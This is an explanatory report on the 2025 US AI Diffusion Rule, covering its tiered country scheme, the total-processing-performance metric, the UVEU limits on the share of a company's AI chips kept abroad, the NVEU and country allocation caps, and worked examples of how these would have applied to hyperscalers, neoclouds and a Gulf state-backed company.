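# US rules on where AI computing may be located: the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, its repeal and what followed

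## How US export controls came to cover AI data centers abroad

The US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. This export regulation governed where companies could install the specialized chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence, and where developers could train and store the most capable models. An approved US company would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed it on November 19, 2026.

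The AI Diffusion Rule grew out of controls that began in 2022 as a restriction on sales to China. Over the next two years, the Commerce Department extended them to more countries, then to companies anywhere with a Chinese parent company, and then to individual data centers. By January 2025, it was regulating how much computing power could be installed in a given country and who could own it.

### Licenses and the reach of US law

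The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls. Its Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technical knowledge. They apply to shipments out of the United States, shipments from one foreign country to another ("reexports") and transfers within a foreign country. Most trade needs no permission. According to BIS guidance, whether an item needs it depends on the item's technical characteristics, destination, end user and end use. The exporter must determine this and, if permission is needed, apply to BIS for a license to send a stated quantity of the item to a stated recipient.

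BIS publishes in advance how it will treat license applications. A "presumption of approval" means it will normally grant the license, and a "presumption of denial" means it will normally refuse. A license exception in the regulations lets an exporter that meets its conditions ship without applying.

Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training large models, is made in Taiwan. US export controls apply to it through the foreign direct product rule, which covers a foreign-made chip if the chip is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the plant that made it relies on essential equipment that is itself such a product. The leading chipmakers use American design software and manufacturing equipment, so the rule covers advanced AI chips almost wherever they are made.

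### From China to the Gulf

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a license to send advanced computing chips, and certain machines for making them, to China. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS gave its reasons as weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. It believed that even small numbers of chips could help a foreign military or intelligence service.

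Within a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had found gaps in its 2022 limits. Some chips outside the limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. Chinese companies were also buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and using and running data centers outside China that contained them, according to press and other public reports cited in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). That rule, published in October 2023 and in force from November 17, changed which chips and which places the controls covered.

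The regulations sort countries into lettered groups. The 2023 rule extended the license requirement to Country Groups D:1 (countries of national security concern), D:4 (missile technology concern) and D:5 (US arms embargo), except countries also listed in either of two groups of closer partners. Group D:4 included the Gulf states, among them Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were planning large data centers. BIS set a presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, and a presumption of approval for the other newly covered countries. On paper, a buyer in Abu Dhabi therefore faced a license application and scrutiny, but not a ban.

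Under a second test, an entity with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country now needed a license for these chips wherever it wanted to install them. A Chinese cloud company could no longer avoid the controls by building in a country outside the listed groups. BIS only asked cloud providers for comments on renting out chips over the internet, including on whether they should have to check who their customers were.

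### Measuring computing power

The 2023 rule also introduced the unit in which all the later limits are expressed. Total processing performance (TPP) measures the computing power of a chip. The official formula, which Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) quotes, is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

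MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, hence the factor of two. In practice, one multiplies the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on.

Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs* gives the H100's speed as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. NVIDIA's datasheet lists twice the speed, 1,979 trillion, because that figure includes the gain from "sparsity", a technique that speeds up the work when many of the numbers are zero. TPP excludes this gain. The H100's TPP is almost the same for 8-bit numbers, since the chip handles them twice as fast but the bit length is half as large. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing under the controls by quoting a chip's speed at a different precision.

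A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into this category if its "performance density", meaning its TPP divided by its area, is 5.92 or more. BIS added this second test to stop buyers from combining a larger number of smaller chips into an equally powerful system.

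TPP can be added up across a building or a country, which made it possible to set limits on quantity. Dividing such a limit by 15,800 gives its approximate size in H100s. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so fewer of them fit under the same limit.

### Approving the data center instead of the shipment

By 2024 each order of chips for a data center in the Gulf required a license application. BIS responded in October 2024 by extending its existing validated end user program to data centers in countries where the chips needed a license, except countries under an arms embargo. Under the program, BIS vets a recipient once, and exporters can then ship to it without individual licenses. Data center operators accepted security conditions in return for faster deliveries. BIS presented the program as a way to help AI development abroad while limiting the risk to national security.

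This modest measure loosened the controls more than it tightened them. However, it had BIS approve the data center itself, with conditions that continued after the chips arrived. Three months later, the AI Diffusion Rule adopted this arrangement and added its location limits to it.

### The design of the AI Diffusion Rule

The January 2025 rule addressed a different concern from the China controls. BIS was now worried about large clusters of chips in any country, because training the most advanced models requires them. Training produces a set of numbers called model weights, and anyone who steals the weights has the model and can immediately copy it anywhere. In the rule's preamble, BIS reasoned that sending advanced models, or the means to produce them, outside the United States raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is trustworthy and the country is an ally. BIS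 also said that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead, and that the rest of the world could not get the full benefit of AI without chips of its own.

Taken alone, the fear of theft would favor keeping everything in the United States, while the case for American leadership would favor building wherever there is power and demand. BIS chose a strategy that "focuses on the physical locations of model weights and large clusters", with more freedom in some places than in others. It put no new restrictions on people who only use an AI model over the internet, through an app or a programming interface.

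The rule required a license to send the most powerful AI chips to anyone in any country. BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule so that chips made abroad needed a license whatever their destination. It added a license requirement for the weights of certain closed models, whose developers do not publish them. It then relaxed the chip requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries. The press called these groups "tiers", a word the rule does not use, and law firms have sometimes numbered them differently.

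**Tier 1** consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said the partners' governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served common security interests. The list included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out some American allies, including NATO members Poland and Portugal.

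**Tier 3** consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The strict rules that already applied to them stayed in place.

**Tier 2** included all other countries, among them India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Brazil and the Gulf states. Most of the rule's provisions concerned this group. The license requirement was new for many of these countries, since the 2023 rule had not covered them.

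Chips could still move by several routes. The table lists them, based on the regulatory text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

| Route | Who could use it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| License exception for Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) | Companies located in Tier 1 whose headquarters and ultimate parent were also in Tier 1 | Chips in any quantity, once the buyer had signed a certification |
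| License exception for Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) | Private companies outside Tier 3 with no Tier 3 parent | Chips for developing, producing or storing such hardware, but not for training AI |
| License exception for Low Processing Performance (LPP) | Buyers outside Tier 3 with no Tier 3 parent | Up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, about 1,700 H100s |
| Universal validated end user (UVEU) | Approved companies with headquarters in Tier 1 | Data centers in Tier 1 and Tier 2 without a license for each shipment, within limits on the share of computing power abroad |
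| National validated end user (NVEU) | Approved companies from outside Tier 3 | Data centers in one named country, up to a fixed total |
| Individual license | Any other applicant | One specific order, with approval likely in Tier 1, likely in Tier 2 until the country had used up its allocation, and unlikely in Tier 3 |

A university in Brazil could have bought 500 H100s under the low-performance exception. The seller would have had to ship directly to the university, because the exception did not cover sales through distributors. It would also have had to notify BIS in advance, a requirement for shipments of about 200 H100s or more. An American cloud company planning a 20,000-chip cluster in Brazil would have sought UVEU status, and a Brazilian competitor would have sought NVEU status or an individual license.

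The exception let companies in Tier 1 buy chips almost freely, with some conditions. The buyer had to certify that, without permission from BIS, it would not pass the chips on to companies from outside Tier 1 or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. A company located in Tier 1 also could not use the exception if its ultimate parent was outside Tier 1. This would have excluded the Irish subsidiary of an Emirati group, for example, because the United Arab Emirates was in Tier 2.

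One company often owns a data center's chips while another operates them. BIS wanted the chips' owner to apply for validated status, and if a separate company operated the chips, both needed the authorization. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming computers, had a simpler exception that applied everywhere outside Tier 3.

### The timetable

The AI Diffusion Rule was an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It took effect when it was released on January 13, 2025, and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, two days later. Companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, but they could use the new exceptions and authorizations immediately, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

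Requirements to protect chips and data, adopt cybersecurity measures specific to AI, and vet personnel had a later deadline of January 15, 2026. Approved data centers would have had to meet standards modeled on those for sensitive US government cloud systems and have an outside assessor confirm their compliance every year.

Public comments were due on May 15, 2025, the day compliance began. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* advised companies to start preparing immediately, but noted that the Trump administration would write the final version, which might differ.

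## Limits on the share of a company's AI chips kept abroad

One sentence of the AI Diffusion Rule required companies to keep half of their AI computing power in the United States. BIS put it in paragraph 6 of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations, a list of 19 conditions for data center operators seeking validated end user status. The paragraph applied only to universal validated end users (UVEUs), the approved companies from Tier 1. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House called it essential that "we do not offshore this critical technology."

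### The three limits

The first sentence of paragraph 6 in the text BIS published covers every UVEU, wherever it is headquartered. A UVEU could not "transfer or install" more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside Tier 1, or more than 7 percent in any single country outside Tier 1. The second sentence covers only US-headquartered companies, which could not transfer or install more than 50 percent outside the United States.

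| Location of the chips | UVEU with US headquarters | UVEU with headquarters in another Tier 1 country |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50 percent | No minimum |
| Any one Tier 1 partner, such as Norway | At most 50 percent | No limit |
| All Tier 2 countries together | At most 25 percent | At most 25 percent |
| Any one Tier 2 country, such as India | At most 7 percent | At most 7 percent |

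For a US company, a chip in India counted toward all three limits. A company that placed the full 25 percent in Tier 2 countries could place only another 25 percent in partner countries such as Norway or Japan. It also had to spread the Tier 2 share across at least four countries, because the limit of 7 percent per country allowed only 21 percent in three.

The 7 percent limit did not apply to Tier 1 countries, so a US company with UVEU status could have put 30 percent of its computing power in Norway, or 50 percent in the United Kingdom. Some accounts of the rule omitted this exemption. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, for example, reported that UVEUs could place 7 percent of their global AI capacity "in countries around the world."

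The duty to keep half at home did not apply to a French or Japanese UVEU, which had no obligation to keep any chips in France, Japan or the United States. It had to keep at least three quarters of its computing power in Tier 1 countries, but all of that could have been in a single one, such as Norway.

Paragraph 6 was less flexible than the conditions around it because it lacked the words "without authorization from BIS". Those words appeared in the conditions on transferring chips to Chinese entities and on training advanced models outside Tier 1, and they left room for BIS to approve individual cases.

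### What a company had to count

A company's total was the sum of the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips in category 3A090.a that it, its parents and its subsidiaries owned anywhere in the world. This included chips in the United States, even though those had never needed an export license. Because the limits were shares of this total, each chip a company installed at home increased the amount it could place abroad.

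The limits applied regardless of who made the chips. Google designs its own AI processors, called TPUs. *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, rates the TPUv7 at about 2.3 times the performance of an Nvidia H100. That corresponds to a TPP of roughly 36,000, far above the 4,800 threshold.

The limit counted AI chips regardless of their use. Epoch AI notes that Google and Meta use many of their AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see, and those chips would have counted the same as chips used to train a new model. A US company could have met the 50 percent limit by keeping advertising and search hardware in Ohio while training its largest models in Norway. A separate condition barred UVEUs from training controlled models outside Tier 1, but neither condition required US companies to train their models domestically.

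#### The measurement dates

Paragraph 6 applied the 50 percent limit "as measured on the reporting dates outlined in Section 10", so compliance would have been measured on February 1 and August 1. BIS set different dates in § 748.15(f) for reports from validated data centers. In the text AGORA reproduces, the report for January to June was due on July 15, and the report for July to December was due on January 15. A company following both provisions would have filed two overlapping inventories about two weeks apart, twice a year.

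It is less clear whether the reporting dates also governed the other two limits. The phrase about reporting dates ends the sentence on the 50 percent limit, and the sentence on the 25 and 7 percent limits has no such phrase. On a strict reading, a US company had to meet these Tier 2 limits with every shipment but the 50 percent limit on only two days a year. It could have had 55 percent of its computing power abroad in October and returned to 50 percent by installing more chips at home before February.

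A company could also have exceeded a limit without sending more chips abroad. Suppose it owned 1 million H100s, 70,000 of them in Brazil, and then scrapped 100,000 in the United States. Brazil's share would rise from 7 percent to 7.8 percent. The paragraph might not have prohibited this, since it forbade a company to "transfer or install" too many chips. BIS did not address the case or provide a grace period.

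#### Reporting and penalties

The semiannual inventory had to cover each facility of the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. Companies had to include chips in transit and explain reductions from loss, damage, failure, relocation or resale. Read literally, one part of the instructions required companies to count only the chips installed in Tier 1, which looks like a drafting error because it left out the countries to which the 25 and 7 percent limits applied. The next part required a breakdown of all computing power outside Tier 3, so BIS would still have received the totals it needed.

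A UVEU had to keep records for five years, cooperate with audits and tell BIS if it failed to meet a condition. For a violation, BIS could revoke the company's status in one country or everywhere, or refuse it export licenses.

The first measurement was due on August 1, 2025, but the Commerce Department abandoned enforcement before then. The limits stayed in the regulations for more than a year afterward. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy checked against the official text in August 2026, still contains them unchanged.

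### Applying for the status and giving notice

The owner of the chips had to certify in its application that it would follow the conditions in Supplement No. 10. If other companies would help run the data centers, for example by guarding the buildings, the owner had to identify them and supply their signed certifications for anything it could not certify itself. BIS intended to decide complete applications within 30 days.

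The conditions covered more than location. An applicant could not have ties to military or military-intelligence end users, as the regulations define them, and even a joint research agreement counted as a tie. It had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies with headquarters in Tier 3. It also needed a credible plan for respecting human rights, or a record of doing so. The server area could not have windows, and the building needed either a permanent guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes.

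Once approved, a company had to give BIS the address of any data center in a new location 180 days before the first chips were shipped there. Under paragraph 5, it also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another under its UVEU authorization, or before building or installing a data center in a country it had not already reported to BIS. A first site in Kenya would have required both notices, and a second site only the 180-day notice.

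Six months' notice would have mattered little to a company building a new campus, since construction takes longer than that, but more to one that wanted to lease a finished building and fill it with chips.

The notices also gave BIS an opportunity to intervene. BIS had promised not to add requirements beyond Supplement No. 10 when it granted the status, but in paragraph 5 it reserved the right to require a license for later transfers or set additional conditions on entering a new country. Although universal status let a company build across most of the world, BIS could also withdraw a UVEU's permission to operate in a particular country if the US or host government ended an agreement between them on chip exports.

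### A voluntary status

No company had to become a UVEU. A company that BIS turned down faced no new license requirement and could still apply for ordinary licenses. The limits in paragraph 6 were conditions for using a faster route, and a US company that did not want to accept them had other options.

The first was to build only in Tier 1. The Artificial Intelligence Authorization license exception had no share limits, so an American company without UVEU status could have put 80 percent of its chips in Norway. In practice, the rule required a US company to keep half of its computing power at home only if it sought UVEU status, and the main reason to seek that status was to build in Tier 2.

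A company could also have built in Tier 2 with individual licenses. Unlike chips sent to UVEUs, those chips would have counted toward the host country's allocation, which the company would have shared with every other license applicant. For most countries, the allocation was about 50,000 H100s over three years. BIS also said it would presume approval for companies headquartered in Tier 1, but did not make clear whether it would still do so once the host country's allocation was full.

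The third option was to become a national validated end user (NVEU), a status the Bureau of Industry and Security also opened to American companies "with certain limitations." NVEU status capped a company's chips in each country at a fixed total, regardless of the size of its fleet elsewhere. The cap would have reached about 320,000 H100s per country in 2027, more than the 7 percent allowed under UVEU status for any fleet smaller than about 4.6 million. NVEU status would therefore eventually have allowed all but the largest American companies a bigger presence in a single Tier 2 country than UVEU status did.

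### Owners and renters

Paragraph 6 applied to the chips a company owned, but the best-known AI developers mostly rent theirs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. This was still largely true in September 2026, when Epoch AI launched *AI Chip Users*, which estimates how much computing power each developer uses.

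The limits did not apply to a developer that rented all its chips. If OpenAI had rented 50,000 chips from Oracle in a Tier 2 country, they would have counted against Oracle's 7 percent. Paragraph 6 would not have stopped OpenAI from doing all its computing abroad, but its suppliers would have faced the limits and had to decide which customers got their scarce foreign capacity.

The cloud companies could have used the same gap. Microsoft rents some of its capacity from "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialize in AI chips, and rents it out to its own customers. If a neocloud had leased Microsoft chips that it owned in Malaysia, they would have counted toward the neocloud's share. If Microsoft had operated the chips, it would have needed its own UVEU status, but its share would not have changed. Leasing chips in a Tier 1 country from a British neocloud would have avoided the limit more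 fully, since a British owner had no duty to keep half its chips in the United States.

Paragraph 6 counted the chips of parents and subsidiaries but gave no method for dividing those of a jointly owned company. Epoch AI points out that outside investors co-own some of the computing power it attributes to technology companies, and it expects this to be true of Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana. If a joint venture were not a subsidiary, its chips would not count toward the technology company's total. Excluding chips abroad would help the company stay under the limits, but excluding chips in the United States would make that harder, because the company calculated its foreign allowance from that total.

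### A fleet of one million H100s

An American UVEU that owned chips equivalent to 1 million H100s, with a combined TPP of about 15.8 billion, would have to keep at least 500,000 H100-equivalents in the United States. It could place at most 250,000 in Tier 2, with no more than 70,000 in any one Tier 2 country. The following distribution would use the limits in full.

| Location | H100-equivalents | Share of fleet |
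|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,000 | 50 percent |
| Norway | 250,000 | 25 percent |
| Brazil | 70,000 | 7 percent |
| India | 70,000 | 7 percent |
| Saudi Arabia | 70,000 | 7 percent |
| Singapore | 40,000 | 4 percent |

If the company wanted more chips in Brazil, it would first have to grow elsewhere. Let *S* be its computing power in Brazil and *R* its computing power in the rest of the world. The limit is:

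S / (S + R) ≤ 0.07, which gives R ≥ 13.3 × S

Each additional H100 in Brazil would therefore require about 13.3 more elsewhere. Some of those could be outside the United States, as long as at least half of the enlarged fleet was inside it. The limit is measured in computing power, so if the company used chips twice as powerful as an H100, it would reach the limit in Brazil with 35,000 of them.

### What one foreign campus required

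By the same calculation, a company needed a worldwide fleet of at least *S* / 0.07, or about 14.3 times *S*, to own a campus of size *S* in Tier 2. Developers usually describe campuses by their electricity supply. If all of a company's chips deliver the same computing power per watt, a 1-gigawatt campus would have required a fleet of about 14 gigawatts, and a 5-gigawatt campus about 71 gigawatts.

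New campuses generally have newer chips, which makes the requirement harder to meet. If the chips on the campus delivered twice as much computing power per watt as the company's other chips, a 1-gigawatt site would count as 2 gigawatts. The company would then need about 27 gigawatts elsewhere instead of 13.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported that all the AI chips in Epoch AI's database required a little over 10 gigawatts. That figure covers the chips alone, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center draws roughly twice as much. One gigawatt of data center capacity therefore supported about 750,000 H100-equivalents. To own that many in one Tier 2 country under the 7% limit, a company needed about 10.7 million in total, more than two-thirds of the 15 million in the database.

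No company had enough chips to fill a 5-gigawatt campus within the 7 percent limit. That would have required a fleet of about 54 million H100-equivalents, and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (Epoch AI, 2026) put the computing power of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million. Google had the largest fleet at that time, about 5 million by Epoch AI's estimate. Seven percent of that would have been 350,000, enough for a little under half a gigawatt of data center.

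Several companies could have shared a campus, however, because paragraph 6 applied the 7 percent limit to each company separately and did not limit the total that UVEUs could place in a country. Five companies with fleets of about 2.9 gigawatts each could have placed 200 megawatts each on one campus, for a total of one gigawatt. BIS was directly restricting each company's dependence on a foreign host, and only indirectly the host's importance to AI.

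### How the limits compare with real fleets

Whether the limits would have forced any company to change its plans depends on where its chips already were, and there is little public evidence on this. Epoch AI's ownership estimates don't include location, and Epoch notes only that the big American cloud companies fairly often build abroad. National totals are better documented and are enough to set rough bounds.

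Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, according to customs records and domestic production data, 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. It also reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, five American "hyperscalers" (the companies with the largest data center networks), owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

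The hyperscalers would have the largest possible share of their chips abroad if all other owners, who hold 29 percent of the world's computing power, kept everything in the United States. The United States has 72 percent of the world's computing power, so the hyperscalers would still own the other 43 points there. Since they own 71 percent of the world total, about 61 percent of their combined fleet (43/71) would be in the United States, comfortably above the required half.

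That assumption is too extreme, because Chinese companies own some of the 29 percent and keep most of it in China. The United States and China together have 82 percent, which leaves 18 percent for all other countries. Even if the hyperscalers owned every AI chip in those other countries, and none in China, their foreign chips would make up 18/71, or about 25 percent, of their combined fleet. Some of those chips were in Tier 1 partner countries, so the share in Tier 2 must have been lower. As a group, the five were probably well within both the 50 percent and 25 percent limits.

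This estimate combines two datasets with different methods and end dates. It could also hide an outlier, since a company with 5 percent of the world's computing power could have had most of it abroad without moving the group's average much. Other evidence points in the same direction, though. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, the month the department dropped the rule. The American share of new computing power then rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the customs data by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

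The 7 percent limit was probably the only one that would have constrained the hyperscalers, and only for a very large project in a single Tier 2 country. The five companies together had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If each had placed its full 7 percent in the same country, that country would have hosted about 1 million, some 20 times the standard country allocation. Within that limit, a hyperscaler could have served customers across Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, but could not have made one of those countries a main base for its computing.

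Smaller cloud companies would have reached the limit much sooner. A neocloud with 200,000 H100-equivalents could have placed only 14,000 in any one Tier 2 country. To open a cluster of 50,000 in the Gulf, it would have needed a fleet of about 714,000. A hyperscaler with several million chips could have built the same cluster without approaching its limit. The same percentages applied to all UVEUs, but they favored companies that already had large fleets in Tier 1.

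AI developers that wanted to stop renting chips would have been in the weakest position. Epoch AI noted in its ownership estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly interested in investing in their own computing power, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. For example, a developer that rented 1 million H100-equivalents and owned 100,000 would have had a total of 100,000 under paragraph 6, so it could have owned only 7,000 in a Tier 2 country. The rented chips would have counted toward their owners' totals. SpaceX, which has acquired the AI developer xAI, would have been better placed because xAI owned most of the chips it used.

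## Chip caps for countries and foreign-owned companies

For companies from outside Tier 1, which could not become UVEUs, BIS set caps as fixed amounts of computing power instead of percentages. One cap applied to each country as a whole, and a larger one applied to each company that BIS approved for that country. Together, these caps determined whether a Saudi, Indian or Brazilian company could own a large AI data center at home.

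### The country allocation

Every Tier 2 country, from Iceland to India, had the same allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country's allocation ran out, and would then follow a "policy of denial". Perkins Coie took this to mean that BIS would refuse every further application, which would be stricter than the presumption of denial that applied to China.

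*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas 2025), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, put the price of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older, weaker chips, so one owner with a full allocation could have trained a model of that generation. In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted companies in these countries to be able to "develop any AI models short of the frontier."

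The allocation was a total for the three years, not an annual quota. If a country's companies had bought 50,000 H100s under license in 2025, they could have bought no more that way until 2028. BIS called the allocation a "cumulative installed base", but chips exported before 2025 did not count toward it. A country that already had 30,000 H100s could therefore have reached 80,000. Chips less powerful than those in the 3A090.a category did not count either.

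BIS planned to track each country's total by adding up the computing power in the licenses it issued, and to publish the totals on its website. It said in the preamble that chips would stop counting once they were broken, lost, resold or moved elsewhere. The regulation has no such provision for the country allocation, and a running total of licenses would not fall when a chip failed. BIS also required a purchase order with each application and generally limited licenses to one year. Both measures would have made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's allocation for chips it might never buy.

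Using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Harithas converts the allocation into 21,987 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,192 of its GB300s, and argues that the seemingly generous cap would soon have become restrictive. The permitted computing power would have stayed the same, since 13,192 GB300s have about the same TPP as 50,000 H100s, but it would have shrunk relative to everyone else's. By the end of 2025, the allocation equaled about 0.25 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates chipmakers had sold worldwide.

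Malaysia would have reached the cap early. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said the country had been adding around three gigawatts of data center capacity over the last few years. At 750,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, the worldwide ratio derived earlier from Epoch AI's figures, the allocation would have filled about 67 megawatts, or 2 percent of those three gigawatts. This comparison overstates the shortfall, because not all data centers are for AI and some of the new capacity belonged to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, which could have applied for UVEU status.

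#### Doubling the allocation

BIS could as much as double a country's allocation, to 1.58 billion TPP (about 100,000 H100s), if that country's government gave assurances that it would protect the chips. The White House described broader agreements, under which governments would align their policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

A company that wanted more chips than the allocation allowed could prompt such talks by saying so in its license application and naming the foreign officials whom BIS should contact. BIS had not listed any country for a higher allocation when it published the rule. A listed country would have remained in Tier 2, so its companies would still have needed licenses for large orders and could not have become UVEUs.

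### Small orders

Under the low-performance exception, each buyer could order chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year without the order counting toward the country allocation. The White House said the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were small enough to qualify, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations.

The limit applied to the buyer's ultimate parent, so a corporate group could not exceed it by ordering through subsidiaries. But BIS did not limit the number of buyers, so thirty unrelated companies in one country could have imported 51,000 H100s in a single year, more than the country's three-year allocation. The exception did not cover transfers within a country, so the companies could not have used it to transfer the chips to a single owner afterward.

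If a company from Tier 1 owned chips that another company operated, it could count them toward the operator's annual limit instead of its own. An American cloud company could therefore have placed 1,700 H100s a year with each of several local operators.

### The schedule for approved companies

A company that needed more chips could apply for NVEU status, separately for each country. Under the rule's schedule, its cap rose every quarter until the start of 2027. The table gives selected steps from AGORA's copy of the regulatory text, with approximate H100 equivalents.

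| Period | Cap per company in each country | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million TPP | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million TPP | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 million TPP | 120,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million TPP | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 million TPP | 320,000 |

Each figure is the cumulative total a company could have in the country at that time. The cap rose by about 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026 and by about 50,000 a quarter after that. From then on, a single NVEU could have added about as much computing power each quarter as all license applicants in a country could share over three years. NVEU chips did not count toward the country allocation.

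The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based the schedule on the size of the clusters used to train the largest models and the growth it expected over three years. It set the caps about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. If American developers had built faster than BIS expected, NVEUs would have fallen further behind.

The lag also applied to each company separately, so it limited the cluster that one foreign owner could assemble. BIS allowed several NVEUs in one country, each with its own cap, and set no limit on their combined total. Two of them could have had 640,000 H100s between them in 2027.

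#### Conditions for foreign applicants

NVEUs had to meet most of the same conditions as UVEUs, and BIS could add others depending on the country. Applicants had to list their current and potential customers and show they could verify that the chips had not left the country, for example by measuring how quickly the chips responded to signals from nearby secure servers.

BIS was inconsistent about the role of the host government. One provision made companies from Tier 2 eligible only if their government had an arrangement with the United States, while another said that the United States might seek assurances before granting the status. Harithas describes applicants as "strongly encouraged" to secure such assurances first. On the stricter reading, a company that met every technical condition could still have been ineligible because its government had no arrangement with the United States.

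Harithas also expected Tier 2 companies to have more trouble meeting the conditions than large Tier 1 cloud companies, which already had the necessary security and compliance systems. Many Tier 2 countries had installed Chinese networking equipment because it was cheaper, and replacing it would have been complicated and expensive.

### A state-backed company in the Gulf

A company owned by the government of the United Arab Emirates might have wanted to build the largest possible AI cluster at home by 2027. Small orders would have given it at most 5,100 H100s over three years. It might have received none, because the country belongs to Country Group D:4, and § 740.2 of the regulations lists the only license exceptions that exporters can use to send such chips there. In AGORA's copy of the rule, the list includes the other two new exceptions but not the one for small orders. This was probably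 an oversight, since the small-order provision itself excludes only Tier 3.

With individual licenses, the company could have obtained up to 50,000 H100s, or 100,000 if its government had secured the full increase. BIS did not reserve any of the allocation for particular companies, so other buyers in the country could have used it up first.

NVEU status would have allowed the company 320,000 H100s in 2027, enough to fill a data center of a little over 400 megawatts at the ratio used for Malaysia. The cap probably included chips the company had already bought under license, because BIS defined it as a limit on the company's installed base in the country.

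The table compares these routes with the most an American UVEU could have placed in the same country under the 7 percent limit. The UVEU in this example has 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly Google's fleet by Epoch AI's estimate, and is assumed to have 10 million in 2027.

| Route | End of 2025 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati company, small orders | 1,700 | 5,100 |
| Emirati company, individual licenses | 50,000 to 100,000, shared with other applicants | 50,000 to 100,000, shared with other applicants |
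| Emirati company, NVEU status | 100,000 | 320,000 |
| American company, UVEU status | 350,000 | 700,000 |

In 2027, the American company could have owned more than twice as much computing power in the Emirates as the Emirati company. If the American company's fleet had not grown after 2025, the two companies' limits would have been almost equal. An American UVEU with a fleet of 1 million could have placed only 70,000 there, less than a quarter of the Emirati company's cap. The rule therefore favored the largest American companies over a leading local company, but it let the local company grow larger in its own country than most American competitors could.

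The Emirati government could have tried to raise its total by seeking NVEU status for two of its companies. BIS defined the small-order limit by ultimate parent but set the NVEU cap per company, and it did not say how it would treat two companies with the same owner. BIS could have refused the second application.

Moving the company's headquarters to London would not have helped, even if BIS had then accepted it as a UVEU. Under the 7 percent limit that would then have applied, the group would have needed about 4.6 million H100-equivalents worldwide to keep 320,000 in the Emirates.

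The Emirati company could also have built the site and let an American UVEU install the chips. The UVEU would have had to both own and operate them, because an Emirati operator could not have obtained the required UVEU status. The Emirati company could have supplied the land, building and electricity and rented computing power from the American company.

### American companies without UVEU status

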